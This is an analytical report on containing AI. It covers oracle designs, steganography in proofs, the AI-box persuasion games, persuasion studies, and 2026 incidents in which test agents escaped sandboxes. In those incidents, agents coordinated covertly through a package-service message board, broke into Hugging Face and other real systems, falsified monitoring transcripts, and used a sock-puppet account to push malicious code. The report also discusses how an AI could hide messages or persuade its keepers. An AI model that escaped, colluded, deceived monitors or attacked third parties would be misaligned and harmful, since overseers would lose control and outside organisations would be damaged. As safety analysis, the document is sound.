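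A more serious objection was that the filter can verify a proof but not an AI's claim that it couldn't find one, so an AI could pretend that it couldn't find a harmless proof. If enough of the AIs did this, the first proof returned could be one with a message in it. Each AI that pretended to fail would sacrifice itself, but the AIs might cooperate without communicating, by predicting one another's choices. Christiano at first argued that self-interest would prevent this. He later wrote that the scheme "doesn't work at all", although he thought his post on encryption had held up well.

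Interactive proofs offer a way to check a "no" answer. Suppose someone tells a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend holds them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he did. If the balls are identical, a liar can only guess, and will guess right 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. Computer scientists have proved that a fast verifier that makes secret random choices can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation took.

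An interactive-proof oracle would use such a verifier to confirm that no shorter proof exists, or that no proof of a given length begins with 0. The AI could then no longer choose which proof leaves the box. It could still refuse to cooperate, and might do so selectively to influence the next question. Nobody knows how much extra work even a very capable AI would have to do to give these answers.

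### An agent that gains nothing by leaving

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent sealed in a room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. The agent tries to maximize only its rewards in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets nothing for its remaining steps. Its rewards for the episode are therefore fixed before anyone could act for it outside.

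This reasoning has a loophole. The agent might suspect that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and persuade the operator to start a process outside the box that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, past experience cannot refute this suspicion.

Cohen and his co-authors close the loophole by making the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ memory cells gets a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024. They hope that any hypothesis that tracks the outside world while the door is shut will need extra memory, so the agent will reject it.

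They prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually settles for good on harmless hypotheses approaches 1. The proof makes two large assumptions:

- The true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. The agent would have to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, accept that it "is not remotely tractable".
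- Any sufficiently accurate hypothesis in which acting on the outside world could affect the current rewards needs more memory than the truth does. They found that successful game-playing programs use more memory in larger environments, which is only weak support.

The word "eventually" also matters, because the theorem doesn't specify when its guarantee takes hold. For the time before that, the paper gives only an informal argument that the agent would learn that an open door ends its rewards long before it knew enough to plan anything outside.

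The design removes a motive for escape but does not limit how much information gets out, since the operator can leave with everything he has read. The agent will give him answers that convince him, but they may be wrong. It might also threaten to cause harm outside unless he rewards it. Cohen and his co-authors reply that he could defeat the threat by doing nothing outside, since the agent can act there only through him. That is true if he recognises everything the agent has led him to do.

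### The Riemann hypothesis as a test of uselessness

When Bob calls the one-bit box useless, Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that such a box could put some fields of mathematics decades ahead, but thinks it would have advanced MIRI's work by a month at most. MIRI's researchers spend their time working out which theorems they want, and by the time they can state a theorem exactly, they usually already have a proof.

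On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Lean's mathematical library already contained the statement of the hypothesis, so the theorem was predetermined, as Alice wanted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, so a sealed box could run several checkers in an afternoon.

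The first readers of this proof got little more than Alice's box would have given them. The code has no comments, and *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the argument from beginning to end. Knowing only that the hypothesis had been proved was still very useful, because thousands of published results assume it and no longer depend on a conjecture.

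But Alice's box would also have discarded the proof. Mathematicians usually learn methods from a great proof that they can use elsewhere, and Alpöge expects people to simplify this one massively. They couldn't do either if the box had output only a 1, and they couldn't recheck the proof if someone later found a flaw in the verifier. Lean had a bug in 2026 that affected the soundness of its checker, as Xena notes, and a hostile AI would have strong reason to look for another.

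Bob's claim that people rarely know which theorem they want looks too pessimistic outside his field. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how mathematicians can now use AI to verify their own papers, where they know exactly what they want to prove. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that one mathematician held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and had to take another route while formalising the classification of finite simple groups in 43.1 million lines (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). Programmers also know what they want to prove when they ask whether existing software has a particular security property. A one-bit box could answer that question, including for software that might be part of the next box.

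Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend the idea beyond mathematics. The AI they describe gives an answer with a proof that the answer follows published rules, for example when calculating tax. They don't cover free prose or whether the rules themselves are right.

So a box that emits only checked results is considerably more useful than Bob allowed. This is weaker evidence that such a box could save the world, since proving a theorem doesn't stop someone else from running an unboxed superintelligence. These AIs also did not work under Alice's conditions. Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof for about six weeks, and an AI that could send out only one bit might have achieved less.

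### When the AI chooses the theorem

The proofs contain most of the value, but the AI could hide information in them if they were let out. With just one free choice in each line of a 17-million-line proof, such as a name or the order of two steps, it could hide 17 million bits, about four times as many as the first picture contained in *That Alien Message*. Keepers could have other software rewrite the proof in a standard form, which would remove some of these choices but not the choice between different arguments.

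Finally, Alice suggests that the AI could propose theorems as well as prove them. For instance, it might show MIRI's researchers an outline of a design for a safe AI and prove something about it. Bob thinks this would let the AI hide a trick in the design, and he is right that the verifier would not help, because a theorem can be true of a design that is dangerous in some way the theorem doesn't cover.

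Checked code can fall short of what people want even when nobody is hostile. OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A verifier with the conjecture fixed in advance would have output 0 for that code.

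There are also far too many possible theorems to vet. If a statement runs to 1,000 characters and the AI has only one free bit per character, it can choose among about 10^301 statements. As a compromise, people could write a list of 1,024 conjectures and let the AI pick which one to prove. That choice carries ten bits, and the keepers could read the whole list first.

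## Persuading the human gatekeeper: the AI-box experiment and later evidence

If the keepers want more than a few bits from a boxed AI, somebody has to read what it writes. If that reader can also open the box, the box is only as secure as the reader's judgement. In 2002, Yudkowsky devised the AI-box experiment, a game meant to show that this judgement is weaker than people think. More recently, researchers have measured how well language models change people's minds about quiz answers and political questions.

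### The 2002 bet and its rules

The game grew out of an argument Yudkowsky kept having. Someone would propose keeping an AI boxed until its programmers were convinced it was safe. Yudkowsky would answer that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human ability, would persuade them to let it out. The other person would reply that he could always say no, and that he couldn't imagine anything such an AI could say to change that.

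In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) described turning this into a bet. He would play the AI and the doubter would play the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours in a private chat channel, and the gatekeeper could decide beforehand to believe anything he liked. If Yudkowsky failed to talk his way out, he would pay $10.

The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. After the second, Yudkowsky wrote a fuller set for future players:

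- The AI player may not offer or threaten anything real. Within the story, the AI can promise whatever it likes.
- The gatekeeper must decide voluntarily to release the AI. Tricking him into typing the words doesn't count. Nor does getting him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but he can resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character.
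- The gatekeeper can't stall by demanding something nobody could simulate. If he asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and both treat the cure as real.
- The AI player decides the result of any test in the story, including what the gatekeeper sees when he inspects the AI's source code.
- There is one gatekeeper, who has both the power and the right to open the box. He may not consult friends or make the AI talk to a committee.
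- Neither player reveals anything but the outcome unless both agree.

Some of these rules make the game harder for the AI player than a real escape would be. A real AI would settle for the blueprint, and it could keep trying for months. Other rules help the AI player. Real keepers could test the cure on cells before trusting it, and they could go home and ask a colleague.

Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret because he expected readers to conclude that they themselves would not have been convinced. He has since said only that he used no especially clever trick.

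### Results of the published games

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. Nathan Russell released him in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could convince them. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists three further games, which he played after checking that his opponents could afford to lose the money. Carl Shulman released him, but Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky stopped there, with three wins and two losses, because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

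Justin Corwin ran the longest series, 26 games with no time limit. He approached his opponents himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. His series may be more informative because his opponents had not volunteered for a contest they were sure of winning. However, LessWrong Wiki gives no tally of his results, reporting only that he and Yudkowsky got out on "many - but not all" occasions.

A player called Tuxedage lost a game in January 2013 and later won two, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper (Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*). To test whether the win as the AI was luck, Tuxedage played the two highest bidders among many new challengers and lost to both (Tuxedage, in *AI Box Experiment Update #3*). One of these games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. That opponent paid Tuxedage $300 to play and would have owed $750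 for losing.

The fullest account by a losing gatekeeper is Datawitch's *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability, and at first didn't see the point of playing. The AI player, Ra, was a housemate who typed from another room, and no money was at stake. After about four hours, an exhausted Datawitch typed the words that released the AI, and afterwards still found it hard to believe. Two commenters reported that they had played as gatekeepers and won.

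| Games | AI player won | Gatekeeper won |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky as the AI, 2002 | 2 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky as the AI, later games | 1 | 2 |
| Tuxedage as the AI | 1 | 3 |
| Tuxedage as the gatekeeper | 0 | 1 |
| Ra against Datawitch | 1 | 0 |
| Two commenters as gatekeepers | 0 | 2 |

In total, excluding Corwin's games, the AI player won five and the gatekeeper won eight. The resulting 38 percent is not a reliable estimate of the AI player's success rate. One of the winning commenters wondered whether gatekeepers who win as expected usually don't report it, which would inflate the figure. Yudkowsky reported his losses, so his own series doesn't have this problem, but it includes only five games. Even if his opponents had been a random sample of gatekeepers, his three wins would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

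The size of the stakes may have affected the results. The AI player won all three games known to have been played for $20 or less, but only one of the five known to have been played for hundreds of dollars or more. Shulman, the gatekeeper who lost that one, has said he intended to be indifferent to the stakes. This fits the suspicion that people give in more easily when it costs them nothing. Eight games are too few to settle the matter, and the people willing to bet large sums may also have been the most stubborn.

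### How much one loss proves

Yudkowsky calls his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the critics have good reasons to agree. The players were self-selected, and outsiders can't check what happened. Every gatekeeper also knew that a person was playing the AI. One reader asked Datawitch how giving in to Ra could show what someone would do if they believed they were talking to a dangerous superintelligence.

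Datawitch replied that the stakes are lower in the game, but the gatekeeper's job is much easier. He has to hold out for two hours, while a real gatekeeper might do it as a full-time job. The AI player has no software flaws to exploit and is not superintelligent. Datawitch admitted that the lower stakes and the easier job might not cancel out, and nobody has measured the effect of either.

The games are stronger evidence against the claim they were designed to test. Yudkowsky was answering people who could not imagine being convinced against their will. If someone is certain that he would never open the box and then opens it after four hours of typing, his certainty was a bad guide to what he would do. A single honest case weakens the general rule that a person who feels this certain is safe, though it doesn't show how often such people give way.

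How much a gatekeeper's report that he gave in should move a sceptic depends heavily on whether the report is honest. Suppose a sceptic is 95 percent sure that confident gatekeepers give in to a human player about one time in 1,000, and gives the other 5 percent to the view that they do so one time in five. If he sees a confident gatekeeper give in, and has no doubt that it was real, his confidence in the second view should rise from 5 to about 91 percent. But if gatekeepers who hold out have a 10 percent chance of saying they gave in, perhaps to make people take AI more seriously, a report of a loss should raise his confidence only from 5 to about 13 percent.

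These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a drawback of secrecy. Keeping the log secret protects the players' privacy and stops readers from telling themselves that they would have held out, but it also means the sceptic's most natural explanation can't be ruled out. There are easy ways to reduce the doubt. Hal Finney, a member of the mailing list, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, so that everyone could see how committed he was, and Yudkowsky promised to propose this next time. A reader of Datawitch's account suggested that a trusted third party could read the log and report only limited facts, such as whether anyone had paid a bribe.

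Outright collusion seems unlikely in Yudkowsky's case. If he had arranged his early wins, he would have known he had no special talent for the game and would have had little reason to play strangers for large sums and lose. Shulman went on supporting boxing after he released the AI, so whatever persuaded him to release it evidently did not convince him that boxes are useless.

Other people remain sure that they would win. One of Datawitch's readers offered to play as gatekeeper and bet $10,000 against $1,000, or up to ten times those amounts, that no human player could get out. The bet favors any player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of getting out. The offer is stronger evidence of confidence than a forum comment, though Datawitch was confident too. If this reader is right, some people can hold out against any human, and a laboratory might be able to select them, but they would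 still have to hold out against something smarter than any human.

### Einstein and the cat

Generalizing from human players to a superintelligence assumes that greater intelligence brings greater power over other minds. The programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski attacked this assumption in a 2016 talk, using the example of Einstein trying to get a cat into a carrier. If the cat didn't want to go in, Einstein could not have persuaded it, despite his far greater intelligence, and would have had to use force.

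The usual reply is that persuasion doesn't require argument. People get cats into carriers by putting food inside or by leaving the carrier open for a week until the cat is used to it. This works because people understand what cats want and fear much better than cats understand people. Similarly, an AI might exploit a gatekeeper's loneliness, ambition or sense of justice.

The comparison to a cat and its owner is a good reply to the claim that a stubborn listener can't be swayed, but it overstates the boxed AI's control. A cat's owner controls the food, the doors and the room, while the AI controls only what appears on a screen. The comparison also understates how much words can influence the gatekeeper. They have very little effect on a cat, but a person may quit a job or join a war because of something he has read.

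Cegłowski is right that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee influence. Researchers can measure whether greater intelligence brings more influence over people through text, at least for existing AIs.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in an experiment with 1,242 Americans. Some participants took a ten-question quiz alone, while others took it as they chatted with a persuader, who was either the model or another participant. Each question had two possible answers, and the experimenters randomly chose whether the persuader would argue for the right one or the wrong one. They promised £10 bonuses, twice the basic fee, to the most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders.

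When the AI argued for an answer, quiz takers gave that answer 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a human argued for it. The gap was larger for wrong answers, which quiz takers gave 45.7 percent of the time when the AI argued for them and 35.4 percent when a human did.

The 45.7 percent overstates what the AI achieved, because people also make mistakes on their own. Those who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62 percent when a paid human argued for the wrong answer and to 55 percent when the AI did. The AI therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as much as the humans did.

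About 91 percent of the people who talked to the AI guessed that it was an AI, but this did not make them immune to its persuasion. A gatekeeper, who knows from the start that it is an AI, may not be immune either. Familiarity may have helped people resist a little, since the AI's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each later question. Ten questions are too few to show whether the lead would eventually disappear, and a gatekeeper might talk to the AI for years.

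Quiz takers also had little reason to resist persuasion. Most people have no stake in whether the first person named Ederle to swim the English Channel was a man or a woman, and they have good reason to defer to someone who seems to know.

### Political opinions

People hold political opinions more firmly than guesses in a quiz. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities tested whether AI models could change such opinions in three experiments with more than 76,000 participants, published in *Science*. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes how participants rated a political claim, talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them to agree with it, and then rated the claim again. The claims covered 707 positions, and the researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

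The researchers tested what makes models persuasive. Tailoring messages to the individual increased persuasion by less than one percentage point. Telling models to fill their messages with facts and evidence made them 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, the largest gain among the eight strategies the researchers tried. This instruction also made the models' claims less accurate.

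Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. Post-training, the further training done after a model's main training run, mattered much more. When the researchers trained a small open model on successful persuasive conversations, it matched or beat far larger ones. Two versions of one leading model, released seven months apart, were the same size but had different post-training. Their persuasiveness differed by more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

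Cegłowski could take some comfort from this, since it suggests that persuasiveness doesn't simply rise with general ability. It is less reassuring for a keeper, because if a small amount of training can turn a weak model into a strong persuader, an AI might become unusually persuasive without looking unusually clever in other tests.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in two experiments. In the first, in August 2025, some participants chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Others watched a 30-to-60-second advertisement for the same policy, or an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the models raised support by 20 percentage points and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. On a second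 issue, the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by about 14 points. The comparable figure for an advertisement, about 6 points, came from an earlier study because a technical fault blanked out the video in this one.

The second experiment, in November 2025, was closer to the gatekeeper's situation because the model always argued against the belief the participant had just stated. The table shows how many more people ended up agreeing with the model than in the control group, which had no such conversation.

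| Model | Increase in people taking the model's side |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19 percentage points |
| GPT-5 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 12 |

The typical participant typed only 68 words and read about 750. This is strong evidence that a short conversation with an AI can get a substantial minority of people to switch sides on a question. However, Chen and colleagues asked for opinions as soon as the conversation ended, so their figures include changes of mind that may not have lasted until the next day. Schoenegger and colleagues cite research in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which people tend to hold firmly.

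The studies disagree about whether facts make an AI more persuasive. The instruction to use facts, which worked best in AISI's experiments, gave no overall advantage in the newer ones. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 points to 11. Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Opinions moved most when the AI suggested something concrete to do, such as calling a state representative. They moved less when it openly rebutted the participant. Citing sources and numbers made no detectable difference. This somewhat supports the view that persuasion is more than argument, though the AI may have argued most with people who were already resisting.

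### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

Nobody in these studies risked anything by changing their mind. A keeper who releases an AI breaks a rule he has promised to keep, and may lose his job or do much greater harm to the world. He has also been warned that the AI may be lying, unlike a participant who ticks "agree" on a survey.

We can roughly estimate how much this could matter by assuming that people's readiness to do something follows a bell curve and that everyone beyond a certain threshold does it. A conversation about as persuasive as those in the experiments would shift the whole curve far enough to raise agreement from 50 to 65 percent. If only one gatekeeper in 10,000 would otherwise open the box, the same shift would raise that to about one in 2,300. Most of the people who changed their minds in the surveys were already near the threshold, but hardly any trained gatekeepers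 would be.

In the model, a better persuader would succeed much more often. If the shift were five times as large, about one keeper in 27 would open the box, and if it were ten times as large, more than half would. No experiment has measured how much further a superintelligence could shift people. The bell curve is also a guess, and a few real keepers may be much easier to persuade than it implies, for instance because they already think it is wrong to imprison the AI.

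The surveys are large and careful, but they measure changes of opinion that have little consequence for the ordinary people who take part. The games involve people who had firmly decided to refuse, but few have been played, and no real escape was at stake. To fill this gap, an experiment could give trained guards a real rule and a real penalty for breaking it, then let an AI talk to them for weeks. It would be expensive and would raise ethical questions.

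### Several keepers, and readers without keys

Yudkowsky's rules leave the whole decision to one person, but a laboratory doesn't have to. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a discussion on a forum for players of a science-fiction game, a member called Byzantine Laser suggested that the AI would succeed far less often against three or more researchers. Another member, Arenamontanus, pointed out that very few prisoners talk their way out of prison, because they face a system of checks and penalties rather than one guard with a key.

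Yudkowsky proposed committee versions of the game but said he had no time to run them. How a committee affects the chance of release depends on which keepers have to agree to it. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading any one keeper. The table below gives the chances of release if the keepers decide independently. The last column is the same except that, a tenth of the time, the AI finds a case that would persuade anybody.

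| Keepers | Any one can open the box | A majority must agree | All must agree | All must agree, with a case that persuades anybody 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 22% | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 83% | 16% | 0.2% | 10% |

Adding gatekeepers increases the risk if any one of them can release the AI. Requiring unanimity greatly reduces the risk if they have different weaknesses, but can't bring it below the chance that they share one. This is a reason to choose people who disagree with one another. *AI in a box*, a proposal on another forum, recommends gatekeepers with fervent and opposed beliefs, who talk to the AI only as a group and must be unanimous. An appeal to one member's convictions would then tend to put off the others. Talking as a group also stops the AI from telling each of them a different story, though it lets a member who has been persuaded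 help the AI persuade the rest.

Keepers could also read the AI's output without replying, so the AI could not see which remarks had an effect and build on them. This would probably help, since AISI found that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive. It might help less than one would expect, because tailoring messages to the individual added so little. The immigration advertisement, a one-way message lasting a minute at most, still had two-thirds of the effect of a chat.

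Denying the reader the power to release the AI may help more. As one member of the game forum pointed out, therapists talk to prisoners all the time, but no prison gives them the keys to the cells. If the people who control the computers never see the AI's words, the AI has to persuade a reader so thoroughly that he persuades them in turn. If the AI has a 30 percent chance of convincing the reader, and the reader then has a 5 percent chance of convincing someone who can release it, the overall chance is 1.5 percent. That second person may trust the reader as a colleague, but he can also ask why the reader has suddenly changed his mind.

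Arenamontanus noted that even a reader without a key could in effect release the AI by running its program on a connected computer or building something it designed. Yudkowsky's rules don't count that as a win for the AI, so the games have not tested it.

An AI doesn't have to persuade anyone if its owners already want to let it out. Datawitch says that OpenAI and Google gave their AIs free access to the internet within a few months of launching them.

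## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Companies that give their AI free internet access still cut it off for some tests. In 2026, several of these companies learned that AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, had reached the internet from test environments the testers believed were sealed. Some of the agents then broke into other organisations' computers. All of these agents were well short of superintelligence, so a superintelligence could do at least as much in the same environments.

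### OpenAI's sandbox

The best-documented case involves OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, describes the sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model chooses. OpenAI wanted them to stop agents from making uncontrolled connections, reaching forbidden sites or doing anything on the network that staff could not trace. In most tests, it also wanted to keep agents apart from one another.

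Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal package service, which stores software for other programs to download. The service could reach the internet to fetch packages, so the sandbox was sealed only if the service would do nothing for an agent except deliver packages. OpenAI preferred this setup to letting agents contact public sites directly. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that its controls "balanced security and utility", based on what it knew of the threat at the time.

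### From the first note to the alert

The trouble began on 8 May, while OpenAI was training new models. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without the internet. It tried to get them through the package service and failed. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note in the service, in case an agent in another sandbox had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in the service that let them reach the internet.

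In Lampson's terms, the message board was a storage channel. These agents had plenty of potential accomplices, unlike an AI alone in its box, because many sandboxes shared the same package service.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop them. One of its teams saw the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator control of the package service. A security alert the next day led staff to the test responsible, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Over the next two days, staff removed exposed login details, blocked the weaknesses they had found, and rebuilt the service, which wiped the message board. The leaders of the response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

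Tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents got back onto the internet through another flaw in the service, and they soon had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's systems, using previously unknown flaws and login details they had found exposed online.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, and on 20 July OpenAI connected them to the break-in.

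In the earlier formula for an AI that keeps trying, p / (p + a), a is the chance of a shutdown. An alarm raises a only if someone acts on it, so OpenAI's warnings in May and June raised it very little, although somebody noticed each of them.

OpenAI normally uses other AI systems to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not do so during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert could still have come after the agents reached the internet on 8 July. OpenAI also improved its monitoring knowing what had happened, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors would catch the next incident.

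### Tasks that may have had no solution

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can break into software. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may have no solution.

Those 198 tasks, which no model had solved, were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other task. OpenAI concludes that the incident happened in large part because the agents kept attempting apparently impossible tasks. It had also allowed some of them an enormous amount of reasoning. The two causes are hard to separate, since an agent that is stuck on a task runs for longer and has more time to come across the message board.

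OpenAI let outside researchers Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigate the agents' behaviour. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

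The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to get the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer did not check how the agents obtained a flag, so the attack did not raise their scores.

So the agents left the sandbox because they expected something outside to help with a task inside, not because they wanted to be free. This fits Babcock and colleagues' starting thesis that an AI with almost any goal will tend to seek resources, although training may have contributed a lot. OpenAI found that during training the main model had increasingly probed the limits of its environments and had earned rewards for it.

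Anthropic later tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of the company's public models misbehaved less.

The outside researchers had only six days at OpenAI, covered mostly 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI to read transcripts too long for people. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers examined. Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2016 that a boxed AI might tamper with its own monitoring.

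The number of agents probably mattered as much as their skill. If 20,000 agents each have an independent one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86 percent. If they share a message board, one success is enough for all of them. Some agents read the board and refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical", but their refusal could not contain the other agents once a way out had been found.

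### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already reported an escape in April. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which a simulated user told an early version of the model to try to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. The sandbox allowed connections to only a few chosen services, but the model combined several weaknesses to gain broad internet access and sent the message. It also posted details of its method online, according to Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026).

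The model was told to escape, so the test is evidence of its ability to do so but not of whether it would choose to. Anthropic has since measured how often a newer model tries. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Claude Opus 5.5 sought to escape in 1.5 percent of runs in which it could not complete the task any other way. The figure doesn't show how many of those attempts would have succeeded.

### Connections left open by mistake

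OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. In 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude models had reached the internet and broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces all six to test environments at Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

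The models were looking for a flag, and for most of each run they took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. They did not have to break out of anything, and Anthropic found no sign that they deliberately tried to. The three models involved reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but convinced itself otherwise. An unreleased research model eventually stopped.

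Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Anthropic counted only break-ins, not every use of the internet, so this rate isn't the chance that an AI takes advantage of an open connection.

Other developers had similar news about tests at Irregular:

- OpenAI learned on 29 July that its models had also reached the internet there because of a misconfiguration. One of them broke into a real website whose address happened to match the name of a fictional target.
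- Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular ran. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has collected these cases on his blog, quotes a report that Gemini ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

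These four disclosures all involve the same testing company, so they are much weaker evidence about sandboxes in general than four unrelated failures would be. They do show that one supplier's mistake can affect several developers at once.

An open connection counts as an escape route under the definition used here, because the AI's keepers had not chosen to permit it. In these cases the setup was wrong, so a proof about the sandbox software would not have closed the connection. The security proofs for seL4, for example, apply only if someone sets the system up correctly.

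Anthropic also looked for escapes from its own sandboxes during recent internal tests. Its automated monitors found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach something forbidden outside. They did find that models had used several misconfigurations, though without compromising any outside system. These results are somewhat reassuring about the boundary, but they don't show how hard the models tried to get through it.

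### A test with the internet switched on

The agents in a July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had permission to use the internet, so they did not escape, though the incident is easily confused with the others. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, and used a second account to pose as an independent supporter. A member of the public warned that the code was malicious, and the attempt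 failed. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

The case helps us judge what an AI might do after it escapes, or through a channel its keepers have given it, but it doesn't help us estimate how often boxes fail. An AI also tried for many hours to win over a stranger and failed, which is one small piece of evidence about persuasion.

### Routes that the designers had missed

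OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before agents got out of it. So for this sandbox, as claimed earlier, people's failure to find an escape route was weak evidence that there was none. Staff then repaired the weaknesses they knew about, but agents found another way out the day after tests resumed. Willison reports that the developer of the package service later listed eight flaws and credited OpenAI's staff with reporting them.

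The agents also got through a barrier that offered them no connection to the internet. On 9 July, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls, a second layer of protection, still blocked one of these agents from reaching the internet until it found a way around them through the package service. The controls relied on this service, which had already failed in May.

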